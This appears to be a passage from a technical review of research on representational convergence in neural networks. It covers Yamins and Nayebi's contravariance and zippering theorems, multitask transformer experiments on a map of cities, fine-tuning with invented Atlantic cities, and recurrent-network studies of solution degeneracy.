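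Flat or falling neural scores among large networks do not refute a principle about networks of a fixed size. The most accurate networks are usually much larger than their predecessors, so any pressure from a harder standard of performance comes with the added freedom that Theiss and colleagues found in wider networks. Experiments with recurrent networks have tested the principle more directly by varying the difficulty of the task. But if the principle holds only when networks have little spare capacity, it offers little support for Huh and colleagues' claim that models converge as they grow.

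## Theorems for minimal networks on hard tasks

Cao and Yamins stated the contravariance principle informally, and their definition of difficulty leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi instead measure difficulty with a number. They prove that if linear maps connect two networks at neighbouring layers, many of the networks' individual units must match. They also prove that, in networks without redundant units, agreement at the last layer extends to earlier layers. Both results cover ReLU units and softplus units, which compute $\log(1+e^t)$, a smooth version of ReLU.

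### Weak and strong alignment

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative sums with zero. Yamins and Nayebi compare two networks, A and B, by the original sums. Let $z^A(x)$ be the vector of sums in one layer of A for the input *x*, and $z^B(x)$ the vector in a layer of B. The layers are weakly aligned if

$$z^B(x)=T\,z^A(x)+a$$

for every input in the task. Here *a* is a fixed vector and *T* is an injective matrix, which never turns two different vectors into the same one. A linear map combined with a fixed shift is called affine. Weak alignment is nearly the same as linear equivalence, but it allows the shift and lets B have more units than A.

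Unit *i* of B is strongly aligned with unit *j* of A if $z^B_i(x)=\alpha z^A_j(x)$ for some nonzero number $\alpha$. For softplus units, $\alpha$ must be 1. The alignment score is the largest share of the *d* units in A's layer that can each be paired with a different, strongly aligned unit of B.

For example, suppose A's two sums are a city's latitude and longitude, and B's are latitude plus longitude and latitude minus longitude. The layers are weakly aligned, but none of their units match.

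### Used units as a measure of difficulty

The output of a ReLU unit has a kink where its sum is zero. If the sum is a city's latitude, the kink runs along the equator. Yamins and Nayebi count a unit's axis as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of the kink, the next layer gives the unit some weight, and part of the kink belongs to that unit alone. If a latitude unit receives only northern cities, its axis doesn't count as used, because the ReLU passes on every latitude unchanged.

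The difficulty of a task, *m*, is the smallest number of units that a network of a given architecture must use in a given layer to solve the task within a given error limit. Lowering the error limit cannot reduce *m*. Adding a task cannot reduce it either, because a network that solves the larger set of tasks also solves the smaller one without using more units. But an added task may leave *m* unchanged, for instance if its answers are weighted sums of answers the network already gives.

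### Why the units must match

Suppose that A solves the task within the error limit, and that A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem is that, in the earlier of the two layers,

$$\text{share of A's units with a match in B}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

In the example with cities, A's kinks lie along the equator and the Greenwich meridian, while B's lie along two diagonals. The sums in each network's next layer are weighted combinations of its ReLU outputs, so they bend only along that network's lines.

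An injective affine map can stretch, rotate and shift A's sums, but it cannot remove a bend, which is a sudden change of slope. This is because an injective affine map turns any nonzero change of slope into a nonzero change of slope. So no such map can turn A's next layer into B's, and the two networks are not weakly aligned at that layer.

To be weakly aligned at both layers, B must also have kinks along the equator and the meridian. B's sums are affine functions of latitude and longitude, and any such function that is zero exactly along the equator is a multiple of latitude, so B must have a unit that matches A's latitude unit. The multiple can be negative, in which case one unit responds to northern cities and the other to southern ones.

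By the same reasoning, every used unit in A has a partner in B. Since A solves the task, it has at least *m* used units, which gives the bound. If a layer has 400 units and the task requires 300, at least 75 per cent of the units match. If the task requires 40, the guarantee is only 10 per cent, and the other 360 units may have no match.

The guaranteed number of matching units is a minimum. If A uses 200 units where 40 would have been enough, all 200 must match, because the argument about kinks does not depend on the task. The task's difficulty only ensures that there are many kinks to match.

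Braun and colleagues' linear networks allowed any invertible change to the hidden layer. The theorem shows that a ReLU restricts this freedom. The order, scale and sign of used units can change, but mixing the units with one another breaks weak alignment at the next layer.

Real networks are at best approximately aligned. Let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the typical errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and let $\lVert W\rVert$ be the largest factor by which B's next weights can lengthen a vector. Two units now count as matched if their agreement exceeds a threshold $\theta$ below 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The bound becomes

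$$\text{matched share}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}-\frac{(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega_1+\omega_2)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the threshold and on the family of networks. The proof shows that $\kappa$ is positive but doesn't give its value, which strongly affects the guarantee. With $m=300$, $d=400$, $\lVert W\rVert=2$ and errors of 0.1 at both layers, the theorem guarantees 66 per cent if $\kappa$ is 0.05, but nothing if $\kappa$ is 0.01, because the right side is then negative.

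### How agreement spreads from the last layer

The first theorem does not explain why two networks should be weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi derive alignment at earlier layers from alignment at the last layer, a process they call zippering.

Suppose that A and B are weakly aligned at their last layer, *s*. The sums in that layer are a constant plus a weighted combination of the outputs of layer $s-1$:

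$$z^B_s=b+\sum_i v_i\,\varphi(g^B_i),\qquad Tz^A_s+a=b'+\sum_j v'_j\,\varphi(g^A_j)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the ReLU or softplus function, and the vectors $v$ and $v'$ contain the outgoing weights. The functions $g^A_j$ and $g^B_i$ are the sums of individual units in layer $s-1$, as functions of the network's original input. The alignment at layer $s$ makes the two left sides equal, so the right sides build the same function out of units in two ways.

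If there is essentially only one way to build it, the units on the two sides must be the same, up to order for softplus networks and up to order and positive scale for ReLU networks. Layer $s-1$ is then strongly aligned. Reordering and rescaling units is an injective linear map, so layer $s-1$ is also weakly aligned, and the argument can be repeated back through the network for as long as its conditions hold.

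The main condition is minimality. Every unit in a layer must influence the next layer, and no unit may be a copy or a multiple of another. No group of units may combine into a function without a kink, and each unit must produce a kink that no other unit in its layer shares. Softplus units have no kinks, so the proof uses an analogous feature of their smooth curvature. A minimal network in this sense need not be the smallest that can solve the task. In Nayebi's earlier theorem about two agents' memories, minimality excluded needless distinctions between histories but did not constrain the geometry.

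ReLU networks need a further condition, because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum. Suppose one unit's sum is *x*, and another's is *x* when *x* is at least −1 but $2x+1$ when it is lower. At $x=-3$ the sums are −3 and −5, but both units output zero, and their outputs also match for every other *x*. A single kink therefore does not identify a unit. In a deep network, a unit's kink usually consists of several pieces in different regions of the input space. The theorem assumes that these pieces together identify the unit, and that all the pieces of one unit in A match the same unit in B. Yamins and Nayebi call this last requirement "clobberingly strong" and hope that later work can replace it.

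The networks can also differ in depth. If the conditions hold for a whole block of layers, the units in one layer of the shallower network may have their partners in several layers of the deeper one. This version assumes that no unit's role is divided among several units of the other network.

### Null networks and exceptional weights

A null network is a stack of layers that computes something at every step but returns its input unchanged. If one network has such a stack near the beginning and another has it near the end, their outputs can be identical while their corresponding layers differ. The simplest case uses two ReLU units, one that receives *x* and one that receives −*x*. Subtracting the second output from the first gives back *x*. Minimality excludes this pair because the kinks in the two outputs cancel when they are subtracted.

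Some less obvious coincidences survive. Writing $\sigma$ for softplus and $\kappa=\sigma(\eta)$, where $\kappa$ is now just a number computed from $\eta$, it is true for every *t* that

$$\sigma(\eta-\sigma(t))+\sigma(\eta-\sigma(\kappa-t))=\kappa$$

For example, if $\eta$ and *t* are both 0, the two terms are 0.405 and 0.288, which add up to $\kappa$ = 0.693. One network can compute the first term directly, and another can compute it by subtracting the second term from $\kappa$. Yamins and Nayebi use this to build two small networks with identical outputs and different units in the middle. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Pro took several hours to find the example, and it also suggested key steps of the zippering proofs.

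The coincidence requires one weight to be exactly −1 and two others to be exactly 0, which leaves only 12 of the 15 parameters in a fully connected network of this shape free. The set of parameters that meet this requirement has measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would meet it with probability zero, just as a random point in a square almost never lies on a given line. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the networks for which zippering fails also form a set of measure zero, provided that every relevant family of networks contains at least one case in which the regularity conditions hold.

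### How errors grow on the way back

If the last layers agree only approximately, the error can grow at each backward step. Let *e* be the mismatch at the last layer, and let $L_\ell$ limit the factor by which the error can grow between layer $\ell+1$ and layer $\ell$. For ReLU networks, if the error remains small enough at every step, the matched share at layer *r* is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\,L_r^2L_{r+1}^2\cdots L_{s-1}^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

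where *d* counts only the layer's non-redundant units. With 400 such units, a threshold of 0.9, a mismatch of 0.01 and an error that doubles at each step, the formula gives at least 97 per cent five layers back. Eight layers back it gives no guarantee at all. Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate these constants for any real architecture, though they think that it should be possible to do so approximately.

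The name "zippering" comes from an observation by Thobani and colleagues, who compared AlexNet-type image networks trained from different seeds. A linear map between the networks' layers fit quite well before each nonlinearity and much worse after it, but the fit recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that matching units carry the shared, useful information, while the networks' differences occupy other dimensions that the next layer's weights suppress.

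This pattern supports repeated convergence but also shows that the networks do not satisfy the exact theorem. If every unit had a partner with the same sum up to a positive scale, their outputs after the ReLU would match up to the same scales, and a linear map would fit the outputs as well as it fits the sums. The fit drops after each nonlinearity, so some units have no such partner.

### Transformers

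A transformer passes a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from block to block. Each block adds the outputs of an attention branch and an MLP branch to this vector. The attention branch has several heads, each of which computes how strongly every token draws on other tokens and what information it takes from them. The MLP branch passes each token's vector through a hidden layer of nonlinear units.

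Yamins and Nayebi extend both theorems to this design, with different results for its parts:

| Part | What must match if the conditions hold | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| MLP branch | The hidden units that the task requires | The order of the units and, for ReLUs, their scale |
| Attention branch | The attention pattern and output of each required head | The heads' order and internal coordinates |
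| Residual stream | The whole vector, up to an affine map | The choice of axes |

An attention head compares tokens by taking dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Any invertible linear change to the queries can be offset by a change to the keys that keeps every dot product the same, so we shouldn't expect individual coordinates to match across models. Similarly, in an idealized transformer, one can mix all the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the model's answers.

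Weak alignment can nevertheless spread backwards through the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi match the units or heads of a branch, then subtract the contributions of those units or heads and solve the remaining equation for the vector that entered the block. The normalization step before each branch can interfere with this because it removes some differences between vectors. Yamins and Nayebi construct an example in which two blocks have identical outputs but no affine map connects their inputs, and show that such cases are exceptional under further assumptions.

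Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found vision transformers similar under linear and rotational comparisons, with little evidence of matching coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the comparison used the residual stream, where their theory predicts no such match, and that researchers should look for one in the branches instead.

However, few MLP units in the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared had close counterparts in the other models. This suggests that, in these models, either the theorem's conditions do not hold or the tasks require only a small share of the units. It does not refute the theorem, which assumes weak alignment and does not strictly cover GPT-2's activation function.

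### Duplicated units and similarity scores

Two networks can have matching units in different numbers or at different strengths. A linear regression from one network to the other can adjust its weights to compensate, but CKA cannot, so CKA can be low even when every distinct unit has a match in the other network, as with the network that had 100 copies of one unit.

The same problem affects representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains. RSA tabulates how similarly each system represents different inputs, then correlates the two tables. Theiss and colleagues separated such tables into an essential and a redundant part. Yamins and Nayebi build on this work, proposing ways to remove the redundant part and standardize the weights of the essential one. Under their conditions, weak alignment implies a high RSA score for the corrected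 tables.

A nearly perfect linear CKA implies that the networks are close to weakly aligned, so inferring alignment from such a score needs no correction. A high score is therefore better evidence for the theorems' premises than a low score is against them.

The choice of similarity measure for comparing networks with brains still matters in practice, although Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right one is "a bit moot". They cite a comparison by Soni and colleagues in which scores from regression, RSA and CKA had correlations with one another between 0.64 and 0.73 across a collection of models. The disagreement could come from redundant units or from recordings that sample some kinds of neurons more than others, and the existing data are not enough to tell which.

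The theory also predicts that, among networks that perform well, regression scores are more closely related to behaviour than RSA or CKA scores are. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that many of the networks in that study had random filters and performed poorly, so the prediction still needs a proper test.

### Minimality, training and agreement at the last layer

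Yamins and Nayebi argue that, for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable". Much of this inevitability comes from the definition of minimality, which excludes redundant and unused units, though not rescaled ones. The elephant-shaped hidden layers, the duplicated latitude units and the features left over from random initialization all depended on units of these three kinds. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that whether trained networks come close to minimality is an empirical question. They speculate that brains do, because redundant neurons waste energy, but they offer no measurement.

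Under the zippering theorem, if two minimal networks agree at the last layer and meet the regularity conditions, their earlier units must match, whether the task is hard or easy. Harder tasks strengthen only the guarantee of *m*/*d*, which assumes weak alignment at two layers. The theorems therefore do not show that difficulty causes the last-layer agreement that zippering requires.

Zippering can extend existing agreement between two solutions, but it can't create that agreement. Two networks that compute exactly the same function automatically agree at the output layer, but competent networks often compute different functions, as the two families of XOR networks did. Roeder and colleagues' theorem can provide a starting point at the last layer before the output, but only for models with identical probabilities and sufficiently varied answers. Nielsen and colleagues' counterexamples show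 that a small error is not enough to guarantee agreement there.

Training also does not draw weights at random. Weights drawn from any continuous distribution have zero probability of falling in a set of measure zero, but an optimizer can move the weights towards such a set. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this and leave the question to future work. Stochastic gradient descent has favoured exceptional solutions in at least one case, Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks. Those solutions made the networks more alike, so they are not a counterexample to convergence, but they show that what holds for almost all weights may not hold for trained ones. Even weights close to an exceptional set could make the constants in the error bounds too large for the bounds to be useful.

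The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi expect models with different tasks, such as a vision model and a language model, to be less alike, and leave a comparable theory of that case to future work.

### How much of a layer does a task require?

Yamins and Nayebi think that *m*/*d* is often moderate or high in trained networks, despite the objection to the first theorem that modern networks are so large that the ratio must be tiny. They point out that *d* is the width of one layer, not the number of weights in the whole model. A common vision transformer has 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 3,072 units in each MLP layer, which is not many for a system that must recognize many kinds of objects. Larger language models also keep making better predictions, which suggests that they use their extra capacity.

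This is plausible as a claim about how many units networks use, but *m* is the number the task requires. A network may use 300 units for a task that another network of the same architecture could do with 40. If a larger model predicts better, some of its extra units must be useful, but most need not be.

Spare depth is also a problem, because even a demanding task can have a difficulty of zero at every middle layer of a network that is slightly deeper than necessary. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal width, and nine would be enough for the task. Any one of the middle layers could then pass its input on unchanged, with constants large enough to keep every ReLU switched on. Whichever layer does this has no used units, so *m* is zero for each middle layer.

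Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating *m* by narrowing a layer, removing units one after another, or retraining the network with fewer units. Suppose a network has a 400-unit layer, and researchers find by retraining it that 100 units are enough. Then *m* is at most 100, and the theorem can guarantee matches for no more than 25 per cent of the original layer. But if training fails with 50 units, *m* may still be below 50, because training may have missed a solution. These experiments can therefore show that the guarantee is weak much more easily than they can show that it is strong.

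## An experiment with seven tasks about one map of cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park (2026) tested whether training on more tasks makes networks more alike, which the theorems about minimal networks do not show. Park trained small transformers on different sets of questions about the same cities and compared their representations. Models trained on more tasks had more similar representations, as the multitask scaling hypothesis predicts, though Park calls the result only "partial evidence".

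### Seven kinds of question

The experiment uses 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map by longitude and latitude. Each city's label is a random number unrelated to its location. The training text has lines such as `dist(c_865,c_4879)=769`, which means that cities 865 and 4879 are 76.9 degrees apart on the flat map. The models receive these lines character by character and never receive coordinates. A million distance lines cover at most 8 per cent of the 12.9 million pairs of cities, so a model that only memorized them could not answer most distance questions.

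| Task | Question | Changes to the whole map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Shifting, rotating, reflecting |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline that joins several cities? | Shifting, rotating, reflecting |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | The same, and enlarging |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, and stretching one axis while shrinking the other by the same factor |
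| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Shifting, enlarging |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outer boundary of a group of others? | Any stretching or shearing |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | Any stretching or shearing |

The transformers had six layers and 128 dimensions. Park trained them on one, two, three or all seven tasks, with three seeds for the main comparisons, and usually examined the activations after the fifth layer. After training, Park fitted a linear readout, called a linear probe, on 3,250 cities and tested how well it recovered the coordinates of 1,250 others. Park also compared pairs of models with CKA.

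Park left out cities whose labels began with zero, because these formed separate clusters. Numerical answers never begin with zero, which may be why the models treated these labels differently. Leaving them out was sensible, since a shared response to the labels could have raised CKA even if the models did not represent geography alike.

### One task at a time

Models each trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different shapes. Along the main directions of variation, the distance models formed threads, the angle and perimeter models tended to form two-dimensional sheets, and the compass models formed separate clusters. These broad shapes recurred across seeds. The distance models were the least like the others. Among models that had learned their task, CKA at layer 5 between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and even two models trained on the same task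 sometimes differed considerably.

Yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from every kind of single-task model except the crossing models. The last column of the table suggests one reason for both results. A model trained only on triangle areas could store a map stretched to twice its width and half its height and still get every area right. If longitude and latitude varied equally and independently, CKA between that map and the true one would be 0.75, but a linear probe would undo the stretch completely. No linear change to two coordinates turns a sheet into threads, so the threads and clusters must involve more than such a stretch.

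The shapes also formed early. In the models for the distance, angle and compass tasks, the arrangement of the cities hardly changed after roughly the first 15 per cent of training, while accuracy kept improving. The later gains in competence thus had little visible effect on the geometry, whereas in the Anna Karenina argument a stricter standard of competence excludes more representations.

Training on the crossing task alone failed. Accuracy stayed near chance, the probe could not recover the coordinates, and CKA with the other models was near zero. But when Park combined crossing with any other task, the model learned it. So solutions to the crossing task existed within this design, but training on crossing alone did not reach them. Adding a task can only shrink the set of solutions, but it can make the remaining ones easier to reach.

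The failed models also serve as a rough control. They had the same design, cities and labels as the others, so their near-zero scores suggest that these shared features alone do not produce much agreement.

### Two or three tasks

In Park's comparison, when each model was trained on two tasks, CKA at layer 5 was above 0.84 for every pair of different task combinations. Models trained on the same two tasks with different seeds scored at least 0.89, so the extra task also reduced the variation between seeds.

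The most relevant comparisons are between models that share no tasks, such as one trained on distance and angle and another trained on compass and perimeter. Seven tasks allow 105 such pairs of two-task models and 70 such pairs of three-task models. In layers 4 to 6, average CKA rose sharply from one task to two and then levelled off near 0.85. A recognizable map of the world appeared in the main directions of variation of the model trained on all seven tasks, without any probe.

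The levelling off is hard to interpret. Seven tasks cannot be divided into two separate sets of four, so this comparison stops at three tasks per model. All the tasks also depend on the same two coordinates. Once a model has a good map, another task adds no new latent variable, whereas a new task for a language model might well add one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens between ten tasks and a thousand.

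The shared coordinates also limit what agreement between models trained on different tasks can show. The Anna Karenina argument assumes that different tasks depend on the same latent variables. Here that is true by construction, so the experiment cannot test that assumption. It does show that training can take advantage of the shared variables, which was not guaranteed.

Park trained every model on 42 million lines, counting repeats, but models with more tasks had more varied data. Each task had a million different lines, so training used each line 42 times for a single-task model, 21 times for a two-task model, and six times for the seven-task model. Some of the increase in CKA could come from the larger number of different facts about each city rather than from the number of tasks. Training single-task models on two or three million different lines would separate the two effects.

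### A more prominent map

Because most single-task models already contained the coordinates, additional tasks mainly changed how prominent the coordinates were. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), a shorter account of the convergence results, linear representations of the world exist in all the models, and training on several tasks enlarges them until they dominate the main directions of variation. (The crossing models trained alone are an exception.)

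Enlarging the coordinates can raise CKA a great deal. For example, two models might share only the two coordinates and each have ten uncorrelated private dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. Increasing the coordinates' standard deviation from 1 to 3 would then raise the score from 0.17 to 0.94, although a linear probe could read the coordinates perfectly in both cases.

This weakens the experiment's link to the elimination of representations, because tasks with unrestricted linear readouts cannot rule out a faint map in favour of a strong one. If the map was already present and became larger, training probably explains much of the change. Several tasks may all reinforce the directions they share, while features useful for only one task are reinforced less. The limited computation left after layer 5 may also favour a clearer map when the same layers have to handle several kinds of question.

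### Adding 100 cities in the Atlantic

In the second half of the study, Park used fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The new data described 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. If a seven-task model uses one map for all its tasks, learning the distances to an Atlantis city should place it on the map, and the model should then also be able to answer questions about the city's compass direction.

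For each fine-tuning task, the model received 100,000 lines that involved at least one Atlantis city. To limit forgetting, it also received 20,000 lines from the original training data and, for every task, a few examples without Atlantis. Park then tested all seven tasks on Atlantis. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and a score of 1 meant that the model did as well on Atlantis as on ordinary cities. The scale is logarithmic for numerical answers. For example, if the error on Atlantis is 1,000 before fine-tuning and the error on ordinary cities is 10, reducing the Atlantis error to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

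How well the new knowledge carried over to other tasks depended heavily on the task used for fine-tuning. It tended to carry over less well when the fine-tuning task was one whose single-task models had been less like the others, although the relationship was weak. Park calls such tasks divergent, and distance was the clearest example.

Park then fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, with four seeds. The expected score for a pair was the better of the scores from fine-tuning on each task alone. For example, if distance alone gave 0.2 on compass questions and angle alone gave 0.8, the two together should give 0.8. The pairs that clearly fell short of the expected score all included distance, so the distance data reduced what the model gained from the other task.

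The map showed the same problem. Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The probe placed them fairly well when the model had been fine-tuned on angle and compass, but failed completely when it had been fine-tuned on distance and perimeter. Across all the pairs of tasks, the errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance.

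Neither the location of Atlantis nor limited model capacity seems to be the cause. When Park included Atlantis from the start of training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others. A model with about four times as many parameters still generalized worse after fine-tuning on pairs that included distance.

Park suggests that divergent tasks use "hidden spaces", directions that the main components and the probes do not reveal. The part of the model that computes distances might use the map but also respond to a faint direction outside it. Fine-tuning could then correct the distances to a new city by changing the city's value along that direction, while its place on the map stays wrong. Answers to compass questions, which depend on the map, would not improve. Because CKA gives little weight to faint directions, two models' maps could match closely even if the models also use hidden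 directions like this one. *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning* (2026), an account of this half of the study, also reports probing results that suggest separate subspaces for the new cities.

A common geometry may thus coexist with the modular solutions that could undermine the Anna Karenina argument. But the evidence is indirect. Fine-tuning shows where the model stores new information, but the model might still compute distances between ordinary cities entirely from the map. A more direct test would be to remove the map's directions from the activations and check whether the model still answers distance questions correctly. Park describes the findings as correlational and does not identify the mechanism.

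It is also unclear what makes a task divergent. A perimeter is a sum of distances, yet the perimeter models formed sheets and the distance models formed threads. The latent variables that a task requires are therefore not enough to explain whether it is divergent.

### Same tasks, different seeds

Models trained on several tasks can have a high CKA and still differ in important ways. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on all seven tasks with different seeds, and the models' final losses fell within a 5 per cent band. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the signed angle between two line segments. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups.

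Across models, the share of test answers within 10 degrees of the right one ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models reached 0.30, and 216 fell in the range that the researchers count as no generalization. Most models still did well on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 0.89.

Further experiments traced the difference to the representations. In a separate version of the setup, supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates did not help. When Yang and Park trained two weak models to imitate the layer-5 activations of a strong one, the weak models' accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the strong model's output probabilities left it at 0.07, even though the models' predictions then agreed slightly more often.

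Models that did equally well on the original seven tasks therefore still differed in ways that mattered for an eighth, which partly fits the Anna Karenina argument. But even the best model answered only half of the mixed questions correctly, so the experiment does not show what fully competent models would have in common. The researchers also could not identify which property made a representation good, and simple geometric measures hardly predicted the outcome.

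The same study shows that models trained on one world may not form a single map of it if the tasks never connect its parts. Yang and Park trained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Distances and compass directions within the Americas can fix the size and orientation of that map, but not its position relative to the other. Later fine-tuning on the missing relations, for all seven tasks, blurred the maps together without properly joining them, and none of 25 runs then generalized to angle questions that mixed cities from both regions. Training a model to imitate the activations of one trained on mixed data did produce a joint map.

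Yang and Park found a related effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model with ten public versions trained from different seeds. They taught these versions facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. The weakest version scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 when it was also trained to match a stronger version's activations in a deep layer.

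### Other worlds and other designs

Convergence was much weaker in a world with more than two latent variables. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained transformers to compute properties of permutations (orderings) of up to 30 numbers, such as how many numbers stay in their original place. For pairs of models trained on one property each, average CKA was 0.14 if the two properties were directly related mathematically and 0.09 if they were not. For pairs trained on four properties each, with none in common, the averages were between 0.27 and 0.36.

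CKA was again higher with more tasks, although the two sets of models came from separate experiments. But the scores remained far below Park's 0.85. Two coordinates describe a city completely. A permutation of 30 numbers contains much more information, and four properties capture only a little of it. Park's strong convergence may therefore depend on the map being simple. The number of directly related properties made no consistent difference to the four-property models.

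Meng and colleagues, like Park, kept the number of training steps fixed, so models with more tasks trained less on each. In a parallel experiment with integers, this reduced accuracy at addition from 86 per cent with eight tasks to 35 per cent with sixteen. Adding tasks without adding training can thus make models less competent, whereas the Anna Karenina argument is about competent models.

The integer experiment also suggests that findings from transformers may not hold for other architectures. As Meng and colleagues added tasks, linear probes became better at recovering untrained properties from transformers, but the team found no such trend in a simpler type of network.

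*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) compares small transformers with two recurrent designs, LSTMs and GRUs, on five artificial tasks. On a task with nested brackets, an index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The transformers also performed substantially worse overall, so part of the gap may reflect unequal competence. CKA between designs remained moderate even when all the models performed near chance, so a shared dataset or crude strategy can produce some similarity without a shared solution.

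## Experiments with recurrent networks on harder and easier tasks

A harder task could make networks more alike or less alike. Turner and colleagues point out that it constrains a network more, which might leave only one solution, but that it might also allow several different algorithms. Huang, Singh and colleagues tested which effect is stronger in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024). They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 seeds per condition, and measured solution degeneracy, which is how much networks differ when they have learned the same task and perform equally well. They regard the results as an empirical confirmation of the contravariance principle.

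### Four tasks and three ways to make them harder

Most of the networks had 128 units, and each learned one of four tasks:

- In flip-flop memory, the network remembers the sign of the last pulse on each channel.
- In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses 5 to 20 time steps apart and reports which was larger.
- In sine-wave generation, it receives a number that specifies a frequency and produces a wave of that frequency.
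- In path integration, it keeps track of a position from the direction and speed of each movement.

The researchers stopped training soon after a network's error fell below a limit set for the task, so the networks in each condition performed about equally well. In the experiments on network width, the standard deviation of the final error was 3 to 6 per cent of the mean for three of the tasks, but 16 to 18 per cent for sine waves.

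The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding independent channels. They expanded the flip-flop task from 3 channels to 32, which increases the number of combinations to remember from 8 to more than 4 billion. For path integration, they added a third spatial dimension instead. They also made delayed discrimination harder by lengthening the delay.

In another version of delayed discrimination, the network had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Of the three changes, this is the closest to adding a task in the Anna Karenina argument, because it adds a question about the same inputs, whereas a new channel also adds inputs. Whether or not it has to report the size of the difference, the network must store the first pulse's size until the second pulse arrives. After that, a network that reports only the sign can discard everything else, but one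 that also reports the size of the difference must still represent a continuous quantity.

### Comparing behaviour, dynamics and weights

To compare behaviour outside the training range, Huang and colleagues doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in the other tasks. They then calculated the standard deviation of the 50 networks' errors. This is a coarse measure, since two networks that fail on different trials count as alike if their overall errors are equal. The standard deviation also tends to fall when all the networks improve. Errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have a tenth of the standard deviation of errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, although their relative spread is the same.

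For the networks' dynamics, meaning how their activity changes over time, the researchers used Dynamical Similarity Analysis. The method combines each snapshot of a network's activity with a few earlier ones and finds the matrix *A* that best predicts the next combined snapshot from the current one. The distance between networks *X* and *Y* is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_C\lVert A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\rVert_F$$

where *C* can be any rotation or reflection, so the choice of axes doesn't matter. Suppose two networks each store a point on a flat sheet of states. If one keeps the point still and the other turns it by 10 degrees around the centre at every step, the distance is about 0.25. If both keep it still but use different axes, the distance is 0. The researchers averaged the distances over all pairs of networks in a condition, which makes 1,225 pairs for 50 networks.

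The third comparison renumbers the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference in the weights between units. A renumbered copy of a network therefore has a distance of zero from the original. But because these networks use the tanh function, reversing the sign of a unit's activation, its constant term and its connections to the rest of the network also leaves the output the same. This change generally increases the measured distance, so the measure can exaggerate how much two networks differ.

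### More similar dynamics, less similar weights

As each of the four tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike, as did their errors on longer sequences, but their weights became less alike. Longer delays and the added question had the same three effects.

The added question also led the networks to develop more line attractors, which are lines of stable states that can store a continuous quantity. This fits the argument from elimination, because the networks now have to store the size of the difference, not just its sign.

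The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in GRUs that learned to generate sine waves, and in networks that learned to predict a chaotic system with 16 to 32 variables.

Huang and colleagues graph the main effects without listing their sizes, but a control experiment indicates how different the networks remained. They divided each network's recorded activity into two parts and measured the distance between them, which would be zero without sampling error. The distances between different networks were, on average, about ten times as large as those between two parts of the same network. Harder tasks therefore made the networks' dynamics more similar but not identical.

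The control distances also fell as tasks became harder. For the flip-flop task, the midpoint of their 95 per cent interval fell from 0.012 with the fewest channels to about 0.008 with the most. For path integration, it fell from 0.030 in two dimensions to 0.014 in three. Part of the apparent convergence might therefore arise because the measure gives smaller values on harder tasks. Dividing each distance between networks by the control distance for the same condition would help separate the two effects.

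The experiments with extra channels also provide some evidence against modular solutions in which each flip-flop channel has its own mechanism, chosen independently from two equally likely types. If networks worked this way, mismatches would accumulate, and by the formula above, going from 3 channels to 32 would roughly double the expected distance between networks, but the measured distance fell.

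### Intrinsic dimension and feature learning

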